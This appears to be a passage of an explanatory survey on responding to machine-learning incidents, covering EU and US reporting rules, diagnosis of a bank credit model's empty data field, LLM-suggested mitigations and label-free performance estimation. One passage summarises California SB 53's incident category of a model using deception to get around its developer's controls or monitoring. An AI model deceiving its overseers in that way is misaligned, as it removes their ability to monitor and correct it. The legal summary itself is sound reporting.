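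- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

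Under this definition, the bank may have to report the smaller of its two incidents but not the larger. The empty debts field mainly costs the bank money. Rejecting women because they receive maternity pay could breach EU rules on equal treatment in access to services, and so count as a serious incident even if it affects only a few hundred people.

The American state laws target developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding general-purpose models, so they would not cover the bank's credit model. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them; death or injury after a developer loses control of a model; and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model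 using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

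Incidents involving deception are unusual because a developer needs an explanation of the model's behaviour to recognise them. The damage alone does not show what the model was doing or whether that amounted to deception.

Under the EU's rules, the duty to report depends on the cause of an incident as well as the harm. The provider must report once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first if the investigation is taking too long. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who suspects a serious incident should therefore save copies of the model, its inputs and its logs before changing anything.

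## Can an explanation recommend what to do?

Once the engineer has saved copies of the model, its inputs and its logs, she still has to choose what to change. Feature attribution has pointed her to the debts field, but it can do little more than that. Even at Meta, an expert has to review the suspect features and work out what happened. Before she can act, the engineer needs to know what is wrong with the field, which remedies are available this morning, and what side effects each would have.

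A check against the credit bureau's records answers the first question by showing that the field is empty and the software reads it as zero. This rules out going back to last week's version of the model, which would read the same zeros. Human underwriters can take over, but if the bank gets 1,000 applications a day and they can handle 300, 700 people will have to wait if she sends them everything.

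Knowing how the model uses debts lets her choose a narrower remedy. Lower debts always mean a higher score in this model, so a false zero can only help an applicant. Anyone the model rejected would also have been rejected with the correct figure, and applicants with a recorded debt are unaffected. Of the day's 650 approvals, say 560 show debts of zero. The underwriters need to check only those, starting with the largest loans, while the bank holds the ones they haven't reached. If the applicants resemble Monday's, about 160 of the 560 really have no debts and will gain nothing from the delay.

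### Matching actions to causes

Holding the loans is mitigation and restoring the feed is repair, but even a repair may leave work to do. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha et al., 2026) includes Google's report on an April 2022 incident in which a configuration change delayed Gmail messages around the world. Engineers undid the change and restored the service within 65 minutes. The report also lists longer-term measures, including a review of how Google makes such changes and a plan to introduce them in stages. Without these measures, the next bad change could also have reached everyone at once.

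The table gives possible responses to five causes. They follow from how each fault works, but no study has tested them as a set.

| Cause | Mitigation | Repair | What would make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken data pipeline | Hold the affected decisions, or switch to a fallback model that doesn't need the missing field | Restore the feed and rescore the affected applications | Retraining on the corrupted data |
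| Covariate shift | None if the model works well for the new customers; otherwise, human review of unfamiliar cases | Collect outcomes for the new customers and retrain with them | Returning to an older model that has seen even fewer such people |
| Concept drift | Raise the score needed for approval or reduce loan sizes | Retrain on recent outcomes | Deleting the recent defaults as outliers |
| Bad release | Return to the previous version | Correct the fault and test the new version before releasing it again | Restoring the old model but leaving the new software that prepares its inputs |
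| Capacity failure | Redirect traffic, add machines or put requests in a queue | Remove the cause of the overload or expand capacity permanently | Letting every failed request retry at once, which adds to the load |

Deleting unusual records may help after a data fault, but if customers' behaviour has really changed, it removes the data the model needs to learn from. Retraining may help the model adapt to that change, but can teach it errors if the data is faulty. A system that responds to every fall in accuracy in the same way will therefore sometimes do harm.

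### Testing actions before using them

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing how to respond to a model's decline based on what caused it. It criticises existing methods for adapting to drift as "reason-agnostic", because they retrain the model or bring back an old one regardless of why it got worse. For example, if a faulty sensor makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless, retraining on that batch would be worse than doing nothing.

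Their alternative is a loop with four stages. Monitoring estimates the probability that the model has degraded. Diagnosis assigns probabilities to the possible reasons. Adaptation uses those probabilities to generate candidate actions, and testing compares how the model performs after each one.

One example is a model that predicts diabetes. Monitoring gives a 95% likelihood of degradation, and diagnosis gives a 95% probability that the cause is bad data, 3% that it is concept drift and 2% that it is overfitting (learning accidental patterns in the training data). The candidate actions are to remove impossible values, such as ages over 200, and retrain, or to let the model consider combinations of features. The first action gives better results in tests on new data.

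To score the candidates, the software applies each action *a* to the model and measures the average loss on *n* labelled examples:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f^{a}(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f^a$ is the model after the action, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an example's features and true outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss. The examples come from a backtesting window, a sample the system collects after it detects the change and before it deploys an adapted model. The system carries out an action only if it performs better than leaving the model unchanged, so a false alarm does less damage than in a system that retrains after every alert.

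Rauba and colleagues built a version called H-LLM, in which GPT-4 handles diagnosis and adaptation. GPT-4 receives statistics for each column before and after the change, and the deployed model's performance across ten ranges of each variable. It lists possible reasons, the evidence for each and a confidence score from 1 to 10. In one example, it gave data entry errors a confidence score of 10 because the lowest insulin value was negative.

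Many of the actions it suggested were generic, such as adding variables to account for the seasons, and the researchers often could not carry them out in their experiments. They therefore added prompts for specific records to remove or for subgroups that needed a separate model.

The main test used simulated diabetes data in which the relation between features and outcomes changed and some values were corrupted at the same time. The figures are accuracies after the change.

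| Corruption | No retraining | Retraining on new data | H-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of values in 2 columns | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 5% of values in 8 columns | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1% of values in 3 columns | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20% of values in 3 columns | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

H-LLM did best because it retrained only after removing records that looked corrupted. Ordinary retraining still beat doing nothing in every row, because the relation between features and outcomes had changed since the old model was trained. Whether retraining on corrupted data does harm therefore depends on how bad the corruption is and whether the old model is still accurate.

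In a second test, on five public datasets, the researchers multiplied some features by a constant and assumed that labels arrived late. Retraining changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. H-LLM detected the corruption and reversed it, which raised accuracy from 0.48 to 0.70 on poker-hand data but only from 0.53 to 0.56 on airline data. This kind of fault is unusually easy to undo because dividing by the same constant restores the original values, whereas no calculation can recover debt data that never arrived.

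The bank would have more trouble with the testing stage. It has no labels for Tuesday, and even if it had them, the window would contain the fault. Suppose the old model is wrong on 21% of Tuesday's applications, and a model retrained on Tuesday's data is wrong on 18% because it has learned to ignore debts. The test would favour retraining, but when the feed came back, the old model's error rate would return to 15% while the retrained model's would stay at 18%. The loss also leaves out side effects such as applicants' waiting time. H-LLM's actions change only the model or its data, so H-LLM could not hold a loan or restart a feed.

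Confidence in a diagnosis doesn't remove these problems. Rauba and colleagues measure certainty by entropy, $-\sum_z \zeta(z)\log\zeta(z)$, where $\zeta(z)$ is the probability of reason *z*. Entropy is zero when one reason has all the probability. They prove that the best diagnosis has zero entropy if the system picks a reason according to these probabilities and then an action suited to that reason. The expected loss is then an average over the reasons, so it is lowest when the reason that leads to the best actions has all the probability. But a completely certain but wrong diagnosis also has zero entropy.

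### Advice from language models

Many remedies can't be tested on a sample of data. For example, engineers can't use last week's records to test whether restarting a server will end an outage, so they have to judge the advice before they follow it.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied model-written advice in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, using 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They trained four OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families on earlier incidents. Each model then proposed causes and mitigations for later incidents, given only the title and summary written when the incident was reported. The test sets contained 2,621 causes and 1,780 mitigations.

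Most of the scores measured how closely the models' wording matched what engineers had written, which is a poor guide to whether a recommendation is useful. CodeBERT, a much smaller model included for comparison, produced only two different recommendations for all 1,780 incidents. It still beat three of the four OpenAI models on BLEU-4, a measure that counts shared sequences of one to four words. Stock phrases such as "fix deployed to all regions" overlap with many real reports, but an engineer can't use them to work out what to fix.

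The researchers therefore interviewed 25 engineers who had handled recent incidents. For each OpenAI model, an engineer picked the best of five suggestions and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. The two largest models averaged 3.04 and 3.16 for mitigations, compared with 1.52 for CodeBERT. For causes they averaged 2.88 and 2.56. The highest score that any OpenAI model received for each incident averaged 4.04 for mitigations and 3.52 for causes. These scores overstate how useful the models would be during an incident, because the engineers already knew the answer when they chose among the suggestions. Someone in the middle of an incident would have to choose without that knowledge.

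About 70% of the overall ratings of the models' usefulness were 3 or higher. One engineer was impressed that a model had identified a cause his team found only in its post-incident review. Another worried that after a wrong suggestion, "on-call engineers may take longer time to investigate the problem". The study did not measure how long investigations took.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave the models the true cause and asked only for the mitigation. On 166 incidents, the best model's wording scores rose by about 26% on average, and the other three models' scores rose by 5% to 10%. This fits the idea that a diagnosis helps in choosing an action, although the result has the same weakness as all the wording scores.

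The models in that study are now several generations old. Tran and colleagues ran a more recent, public test on 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or remedy, used GPT-4.1 to condense the remaining text, and asked eight language models for the cause and the remedy.

They then checked by hand the answers that three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) gave for 25 incidents from each provider. Of the 375 recommended mitigations, 97 (26%) were correct, and only eight of those matched the engineers' solution exactly. GPT-4.1 did best, with 39% correct. The models were right about the cause as often as about the mitigation. In 177 of the 278 incorrect mitigations, the models had invented facts. They declined to answer for lack of evidence only six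 times.

A recommendation can be too general to use. In July 2022, for example, customers could not attach files to Google support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. Engineers turned off the attachment feature and undid the change. A language model attributed the failure to "an issue with the backend service, API, or database" and recommended identifying the root cause, implementing a fix, informing users and reviewing the incident afterwards. This advice suits almost any outage and doesn't specify a component to change, but it scored highly on shared wording because it repeated phrases such as "file upload".

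A useful recommendation for that incident would have named the setting, the version to restore and what users would lose in the meantime. The models could hardly have supplied these details, because they had no record of recent changes and, unlike RCACopilot, no handlers to gather evidence from the affected system. Giving GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents brought its mitigations a little closer to the engineers' wording, and the gain was more consistent for mitigations than for causes.

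The benchmark gives only a rough idea of what the best current models can do. Its newest model, GPT-5.2, was not included in the manual check. GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-4.1 on all four wording measures for mitigations from every provider, but Ahmed and colleagues' experience with CodeBERT shows that such scores mean little. The reference answers also contain only what each company chose to publish, and a different remedy might have worked as well.

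### What makes an explanation usable

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) call an explanation actionable if it supports practical action. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, showed them a mock-up of an AI system and asked what they would do with it. The doctors had to decide on a drug dose, and the teachers had to place students in courses. The researchers compiled the answers into a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 actions.

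Six of the categories carry over easily to the bank, although none of the people interviewed ran AI systems.

| Information | How doctors and teachers would use it | What the bank's engineer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Variables behind the output | Compare the output with their own knowledge | Debts are zero for 70% of applicants, up from 20% |
| Alternative outcomes | Predict results and change a decision | The approval rate in a sample with correct debts |
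| Cross-references | Check the output against sources they trust | The credit bureau's figures for the same people |
| Other users' experiences | Learn why colleagues accepted or rejected a recommendation | What the team did the last time a feed failed, and whether it worked |
| Pathways for support | Report an error or get help in time | Who is responsible for the feed and how soon they will reply |
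| Consequences for other people | Weigh the effects on patients, students and families | How many applicants will have to wait, and for how long |

Feature attribution supplies part of the first row, and running the model with corrected inputs supplies the second. The rest has to come from other databases, incident records and the staff directory.

Participants mentioned cross-references more than any other category. Information about support led to the most actions outside the system, but participants wanted to know what would happen after they asked for help. One doctor expected an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes. A teacher who read that the system was 95% accurate wondered what happened to the other 5%, and whether those students would know how to correct the mistake.

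Most of the actions Mansi and colleagues counted were changes in what people thought, such as recognising an option or deciding whether to trust the output. There were 2,190 of these, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 within the system. An explanation can therefore be useful before anyone acts in the system or the outside world. But people only imagined these actions, and the mock-up did not respond to clicks, so the counts don't show that the information would lead to better decisions.

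The researchers suggest that designers write down which action each piece of information should lead to and then check whether users take it. The bank could test its alert by showing it to several engineers and counting how many decide to hold the approvals with zero debts. If most choose to retrain the model instead, the alert needs rewriting.

### Who should carry out the action?

According to Naveed and colleagues, existing automatic responses, such as guardrails and automated retraining, usually carry out a predefined action whatever the cause of the incident. They call for a catalogue that links each diagnosed cause, and its severity, to suitable responses, such as isolating a data source, switching to a fallback model, rerouting traffic or asking for human review. With severity included, an empty field that affects three applicants could lead to a message for the morning shift, while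 one that affects 300 could stop payments at once.

One proposal is to introduce each response gradually. The software would at first only recommend the response to an operator, then carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only after the response had proved correct. Throughout, the system should keep an explanation, a record of what it did and a way to undo it.

The argument for automation is mainly that it saves time. The bank's feed failed at midnight, and the engineer did not look at the approval rate until nine. An automatic hold on approvals with missing debts would have limited the overnight losses. The argument for having a person approve each action is that software can act on a wrong diagnosis very quickly, and the language models that Tran and colleagues checked were wrong about the cause roughly three times out of four.

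How easily someone can undo an action seems a better basis for deciding whether to automate it than the software's confidence. Holding loans by mistake makes some good customers wait until morning, while retraining by mistake may leave the bank using a worse model for weeks before anyone notices. A bank could reasonably automate the hold and require human approval for retraining, deleting data or changing the loan approval threshold. The EU also limits what a provider may change before reporting a serious incident, which is another reason for caution.

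Human approval protects the bank only if the approver can check the recommendation. A message that reads "retrain the model, confidence 9 out of 10" gives her nothing to check. If the message also includes the credit bureau's figures for 20 applicants, she can see within a minute that the debt amounts are wrong and reject the recommendation.

Proving that a response is correct enough to automate will be difficult. Naveed and colleagues propose measuring whether it solved the problem, how long recovery took, whether the problem came back, and whether the response was inappropriate or had side effects elsewhere. Little evidence of this kind exists so far. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

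A single bank would also take a long time to collect the evidence. A system that recommends the wrong response 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of being right in all of its first 20 incidents (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). At three incidents a year, the bank would need almost seven years to see 20. It could learn faster by deliberately breaking feeds in a copy of the system, where it knows the right response and no customer is waiting for a loan.

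## What happens if nobody acts?

The bank's data scientists are away until Thursday, and the engineer wants to know how much harm the fault will do if everyone waits for them. She needs a forecast, but feature attributions only describe scores the model has already given, and performance attribution only divides up a loss that has already happened. To forecast the harm, she has to estimate how many mistakes the system is making now, project how that number will change, and compare the consequences of waiting with those of acting.

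### Two kinds of what-if question

Many tools offer counterfactual explanations, which describe how a prediction would differ if the inputs were different, but usually for a single prediction. Google's What-If Tool, for example, lets a user edit the features of one data point and see how the model's prediction changes. An applicant whom a bank rejected with a score of 0.55 might learn that she would have scored 0.62 with €3,000 less debt.

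A no-action scenario describes the whole system over time. It depends on facts that no single prediction contains, such as how many people will apply tomorrow, whether the supplier will restore the data feed without being asked, and whether someone will retrain the model on bad data in the meantime.

The word "inaction" can also mislead, because it may refer to a robot's inaction rather than its operators'. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design for robots that can explain their past actions and future inaction. In their example, a wheeled robot inspects drums of nuclear waste. One central component receives all the sensor data and chooses among plans people wrote in advance. If an inspector asks why the robot can't go to a certain point, the software does a dry run of the instruction and reports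 which rule blocks it, such as a minimum distance from the drums. This answer would not help operators who want to know what happens if they leave a faulty robot alone. Luckcuck and colleagues had also not yet built the system.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The bank won't know for months which of Tuesday's borrowers will repay. But its model gives each applicant a probability of repaying, and if these probabilities are calibrated, the bank can use them to estimate how often its decisions are right. Calibrated probabilities match how often applicants repay, so 80% of the applicants given a probability of 0.80 repay.

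Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.60, and five people apply.

| Score | Decision | Chance that the decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Approve | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | Approve | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | Approve | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | Reject | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | Reject | 0.80 |

The chances add up to 3.8, so even without knowing what any of the five people will do, the bank can expect 3.8 of the five decisions to be right, an accuracy of 76%.

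Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), a method in the open-source monitoring library NannyML, also estimates the number of each kind of mistake. If $p$ is an applicant's calibrated score and $t$ is the threshold for approval, the expected numbers are

$$\text{bad loans} = \sum_{p \ge t}(1-p), \qquad \text{good customers rejected} = \sum_{p < t} p$$

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which used CBPE on objects in the sky, gives these sums and the matching ones for correct decisions, then combines them all into a standard measure of a classifier's performance. For the five applicants, both error sums come to 0.6. A bank benefits from keeping them separate because a bad loan usually costs more than a lost customer.

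Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that a model's average confidence score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy if the scores are calibrated. They treat each decision as a coin toss with its own probability of success, which also gives a range for the accuracy. If the bank made 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.80 chance of being right, its accuracy would fall within about 2.5 percentage points of 80% in 95% of such batches. With 100,000 decisions, the range would shrink to about 0.25 points either way.

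In a test on simulated data, accuracy fell gradually from 89.7% to 83.8%. The estimate followed the true accuracy on average, while assuming that nothing had changed would have been too optimistic. The simulated scores were calibrated by design, so the test confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about real models. In further tests, where the inputs shifted and calibration could fail, simple averaging often beat more complex methods, but the best method varied widely from case to case.

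Calibration can fail even when each kind of customer repays as often as before. Suppose half of the applicants who score 0.70 are older people who repay 80% of the time, and half are younger people who repay 60% of the time, so the score is correct on average. If a marketing campaign raises the share of younger people in this group to three quarters, only 65% of the group will repay, and the bank's estimate of 70% will be too high.

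Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this by reweighting old examples. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), gets the weights from a classifier that distinguishes old applicants from new ones, as Zhang and colleagues' method does. In the example, each young person in the old data would count 1.5 times and each older person 0.5 times. The software would then recalculate the share of people with each score who repay, and get 65% for a score of 0.70.

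The researchers tested PAPE on 959 combinations of a model and a census dataset. They trained the models on 2015 data, gave the estimation methods labelled 2016 data, and compared the estimates with the models' true accuracy in 2017 and 2018. They expressed the estimation errors in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance variation in accuracy between samples of 2,000 people.

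| Method | Average error in estimating accuracy (standard errors) |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy is the same as in 2016 | 1.62 |
| CBPE | 1.08 |
| Reweight the old examples and measure accuracy on them | 1.04 |
| PAPE | 0.97 |

Chance alone would give an average error of about 0.8 standard errors, so PAPE was close to the best possible. Most of the authors worked for the company behind NannyML, which gives them an interest in the outcome. Even a good estimate may be too coarse for some incidents. For a model that is right 80% of the time, one standard error in this test is about 0.9 percentage points, so an engineer with 2,000 decisions could easily miss a half-point rise in the error rate.

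### When the estimate is wrong

All of these methods fail under concept drift, because it leaves the scores unchanged. If only 70% of the applicants who score 0.80 now repay, the estimated accuracy stays the same. Reweighting can't help because the old examples contain the old relation between inputs and outcomes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the same averaging to safety classifiers (models that judge whether content is acceptable), and its guarantee has the same limit. The estimate holds "within calibration, not through drift".

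*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) examines how much a team can detect while it waits for labels. Solozobov introduced several kinds of drift into a fraud-detection dataset of about 590,000 payments and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected every case in which the inputs changed, but missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. Fraudsters can exploit this by changing their methods while making their payments look like those of ordinary customers. Solozobov also notes that confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) usually overestimates performance under concept drift, so a team that relies on it may not notice that performance has dropped.

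*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimates of performance generalise poorly to data in which one class is much rarer than another, and proposes a separate correction for each class. This could matter to a bank that predicts loan defaults, which are much rarer than repayments.

An empty data field can distort the estimate as badly as concept drift. When the applicant who owes €12,000 appears to owe nothing, her score rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and the bank approves her instead of rejecting her. CBPE gives either decision a 60% chance of being right, but the approval's true chance is 40%.

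The engineer can avoid this problem because she has found the fault. She can rescore Tuesday's applicants with the correct debts, treat the new scores as chances of repaying, and use them to judge the decisions the system made with the wrong data. CBPE could not have led her to the debts field because, as Zafar and colleagues point out, it can show that performance is getting worse but not why, or for which groups.

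### Projecting the decline

Models tend to get worse as the world becomes less like the data they learned from. In the census tests, accuracy often changed within two years by more than chance would explain, since assuming it hadn't changed led to twice the error that chance would produce. The tests don't show a steady rate of decline that an engineer could apply to another model.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, try to learn the rate from a model's own history. They divide past data into periods, train a model on each period and measure its error rate on every later period. This gives a table of error rates for models of different ages. A simple regression predicts the missing entries from four inputs: when a model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and a measure of how far the data have shifted. The forecasts include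 models that haven't been trained yet, because a team deciding whether to retrain needs to know how well the new model would do.

The forecast uses a simple regression because, in practice, a team has at most 10 to 20 past models and datasets to learn from. It also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. This may be reasonable for changes in electricity prices or customers' tastes, but the past data contains no example of a data feed suddenly failing.

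The cause of a sudden fault helps predict whether the harm will stay steady, grow or pass. An empty data field will probably do about the same harm each day until somebody restores the data. Dirt on a camera lens builds up, so the errors increase. A surge in traffic often passes without intervention. An engineer therefore needs at least a rough diagnosis before she can say what will happen if she leaves the fault alone.

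A forecast should also become less certain as it extends further ahead. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes a way to estimate performance without labels as data shift gradually, and finds that the estimate's error may grow in proportion to time. The method also measures the uncertainty of its estimate. When this gets too high, it selects the few examples that contribute most to the uncertainty, so that they can be given true labels. A hospital could get these labels quickly by having a doctor check 50 scans in an afternoon, but a bank would have to wait much longer to learn whether 50 people repay their loans.

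### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

Suppose a payment company's fraud model makes 100,000 decisions a day. Its error rate is now 0.5 percentage points too high and will rise by another 0.1 points each day. Each error costs €10. A repair would cost €20,000 and take three days to work.

On the first day, the fault causes 500 extra errors, which cost €5,000. The second day costs €6,000 and the third €7,000. Even if the company orders the €20,000 repair at once, it loses €18,000 during the three days before the repair takes effect, so acting costs €38,000 in all. Waiting costs €35,000 if the fault lasts five days and €45,000 if it lasts six. The company should therefore wait if a planned update will remove the fault after five days, but pay for the repair if the update is a week away.

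This result depends on the assumed trend.

| Daily change in the excess error rate | Cost of acting at once | When waiting becomes more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.1 points | €32,000 | Never, because the fault costs €15,000 in all |
| No change | €35,000 | On day 8 |
| Rises by 0.1 points | €38,000 | On day 6 |
| Rises by 0.2 points | €41,000 | On day 5 |
| Doubles | €55,000 | On day 4 |

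All five trends start with the same €5,000 loss, so the company can't identify the trend from one day's figures. It may be worth waiting a day. If the excess is rising by 0.1 points a day and the fault lasts, ordering the repair a day late adds €8,000, the loss on day 4. If the fault disappears overnight, the company saves the €20,000 repair. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of the fault disappearing overnight is more than about 29%, the point at which the expected saving equals the expected extra loss.

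The company also has to be able to measure the excess. With 100,000 decisions a day, chance variation is small enough that an excess of half a percentage point would be visible. But an estimate made without labels can be off by as much as its calibration error, and Kivimäki and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.63%, due to sampling chance, even in data they had constructed to be calibrated. An error of that size could hide the whole excess or make one appear where there is none. A price of €10 per error doesn't account for who is harmed or whether the harm can be undone, so the company has to weigh those separately.

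### Deciding when to retrain

Regol and colleagues compare acting with waiting for one particular action, retraining. They define the total cost over *T* periods as

$$C = eN\Bigl(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t\Bigr), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Here *c* is the cost of retraining once, *e* the cost of an error, *N* the number of predictions in each period, *R* the number of times the team retrains, and $\text{err}_t$ the error rate of the model in use in period *t*. The ratio α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If the payment company could retrain its model for €20,000, α would be 20,000/(10 × 100,000) = 0.02. Retraining would then cost as much as a rise of two percentage points in the error rate for one day.

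They also prove that the best schedule includes at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, where *L* is the largest difference in error rate between models trained in consecutive periods. If each extra day of age raises the fraud model's error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, *L* is 0.001 and the square root is about 4.5. Over five days the limit is about 0.5, so the company should not retrain at all. A limit above 1 would not prove that retraining is worthwhile.

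For less obvious cases, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) uses the predicted error rates to calculate a range of future costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model. It then compares the 95th percentiles, the costs that each option has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose keeping the model would most likely cost €35,000, with a 5% chance of exceeding €60,000, while retraining would most likely cost €38,000, with a 5% chance of exceeding €45,000. UPF would choose retraining because its 95th percentile is €15,000 lower, even though its most likely cost is €3,000 higher.

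The researchers tested UPF on five real datasets and two artificial ones. They compared it with methods including ADWIN, which retrains whenever it detects a shift in the data, and CARA, an earlier method that accounts for the cost of retraining. They also calculated the best possible retraining schedule, which requires perfect knowledge of the future. The next table shows the results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. Total cost is the part of the formula in brackets, and lower is better.

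| Method | Retrainings when α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings when α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

When retraining cost little, the best schedule averaged 83% accuracy, while a model that was never retrained averaged about 66%. When retraining cost nine times as much, the best schedule never retrained, even though the old model was no more accurate than in the first case. The drift detector ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases because it ignores cost.

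Averaged over a range of values for α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better at predicting flight delays. UPF's lead over the next best method was 18% on photographs of wild animals and 5% on electricity prices, but less than half a percent on three datasets. The electricity results for α = 0.9 suggest that small differences may be due to chance. Neither CARA nor the best schedule retrained there, so their costs should have been the same, but the reported costs differ by 0.10, which is more than UPF's lead of 0.09 over CARA.

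Retraining is the wrong action for the bank because its new data contain the fault. The cost formula would work just as well for holding loans or restoring a feed, but UPF's forecasts would not apply to those actions because they come from a table of retrained models. A team would need similar records of what happened after each of its other responses.

### When an incident feeds on itself

Even a well-measured trend can be misleading if the system's mistakes affect the data it learns from. Vishnampet and colleagues describe how this can happen with Meta's advertising models. Suppose people engage with ad A 2% of the time and with ad B 3% of the time. If a corrupted feature raises the prediction for A to 4%, the system shows A instead of B and gets less engagement than predicted, so the labels change as well as the feature.

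These views then become training data for the next model. The data contains too many ads like A, which the system would not normally have shown, along with those ads' other features. The next model may therefore change how it treats features that were correct all along. That model then chooses the next round of ads, so the damage can spread quickly.

Extrapolating from the first few days would miss this. Suppose the payment company's excess error rate stays at 0.5 points for three days. With no visible trend, waiting appears cheaper than a repair until day 8. But on day 4 a new model trained on the bad data goes live, and the excess jumps to 1.5 points. By the end of day 5, waiting has cost €45,000, compared with €35,000 for a repair ordered on the first day. The late repair is also harder, because the company has to remove the bad examples and retrain the model as well as restore the feature.

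Vishnampet and colleagues do not measure how fast such a cascade grows. A team that knows its training schedule can still include in its forecast the date when corrupted data will reach the next model. Delaying that model's training may be the easiest way to gain time.

People can also change the trend. If brokers notice that the bank is approving almost anyone, they may send it their riskiest customers. Errors would then rise even though the software had not got any worse.

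### Learning from cases in which nobody waited

If operators have always stepped in, records of past incidents contain no examples of inaction from which to forecast its cost. Suppose the bank has had ten jumps in approvals, and each time an engineer paused the system within four hours. The average loss was €20,000. A model trained on these records would predict a loss of €20,000 for the next jump, but the losses were that small because an engineer acted each time. Someone relying on the prediction might wrongly conclude that such incidents are too minor to wake anyone at night.

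Cases in which people did wait are also a biased sample. In nearly half of the Microsoft incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, engineers watched without intervening. They presumably chose to wait because those incidents looked likely to resolve on their own, so the outcomes are weak evidence of what would have happened if engineers had waited in the others. Regol and colleagues face a milder form of the problem. Once their method is running, the records contain only the models the team decided to train. They avoid this during an initial period by training a model at every step, whether or not it is needed.

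After retraining a model, a team can check with little effort how the old one would have performed. It keeps a copy of the old model, runs it on new data without using its decisions, and compares the two models when the labels arrive. For most other incidents, the team has to use one of the following methods to estimate what would have happened if it had not acted.

In a **replay**, the team feeds recorded inputs through a copy of the system with the fault in place, without intervening. Setting debts to zero in an earlier month's applications is a simple replay. Replay can't show how people would have reacted to different decisions. For instance, Meta's records don't show whether a user would have clicked on an ad that the system never displayed.

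To build a **causal model**, somebody writes down how the fault leads to harm and puts a number on each step. The model can include reactions that a replay leaves out, such as brokers sending riskier customers. Some of the numbers will be guesses, but colleagues can see each guess and dispute it.

In a **limited trial**, the team repairs the system for most cases and leaves a small random share as it is. If the payment company left 5% of its decisions unrepaired, the fault would cause about 25 extra errors and cost €250 a day. But with a normal error rate of 15%, the rate in a sample of 5,000 decisions varies by chance by about half a percentage point from day to day. That is as large as the effect, so the trial would have to run for a couple of weeks. It would also leave some customers exposed to a known fault. That may be acceptable for a slightly outdated model, but a bank could hardly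 justify it if the fault led people into debts they couldn't repay.

Little of the research described here directly addresses what happens if nobody acts. Label-free estimation measures current performance, and UPF forecasts the effect of retraining on a schedule. Regol and colleagues found few works even on that narrower problem. None of these methods would estimate the harm from waiting a few days to respond to a sudden fault.

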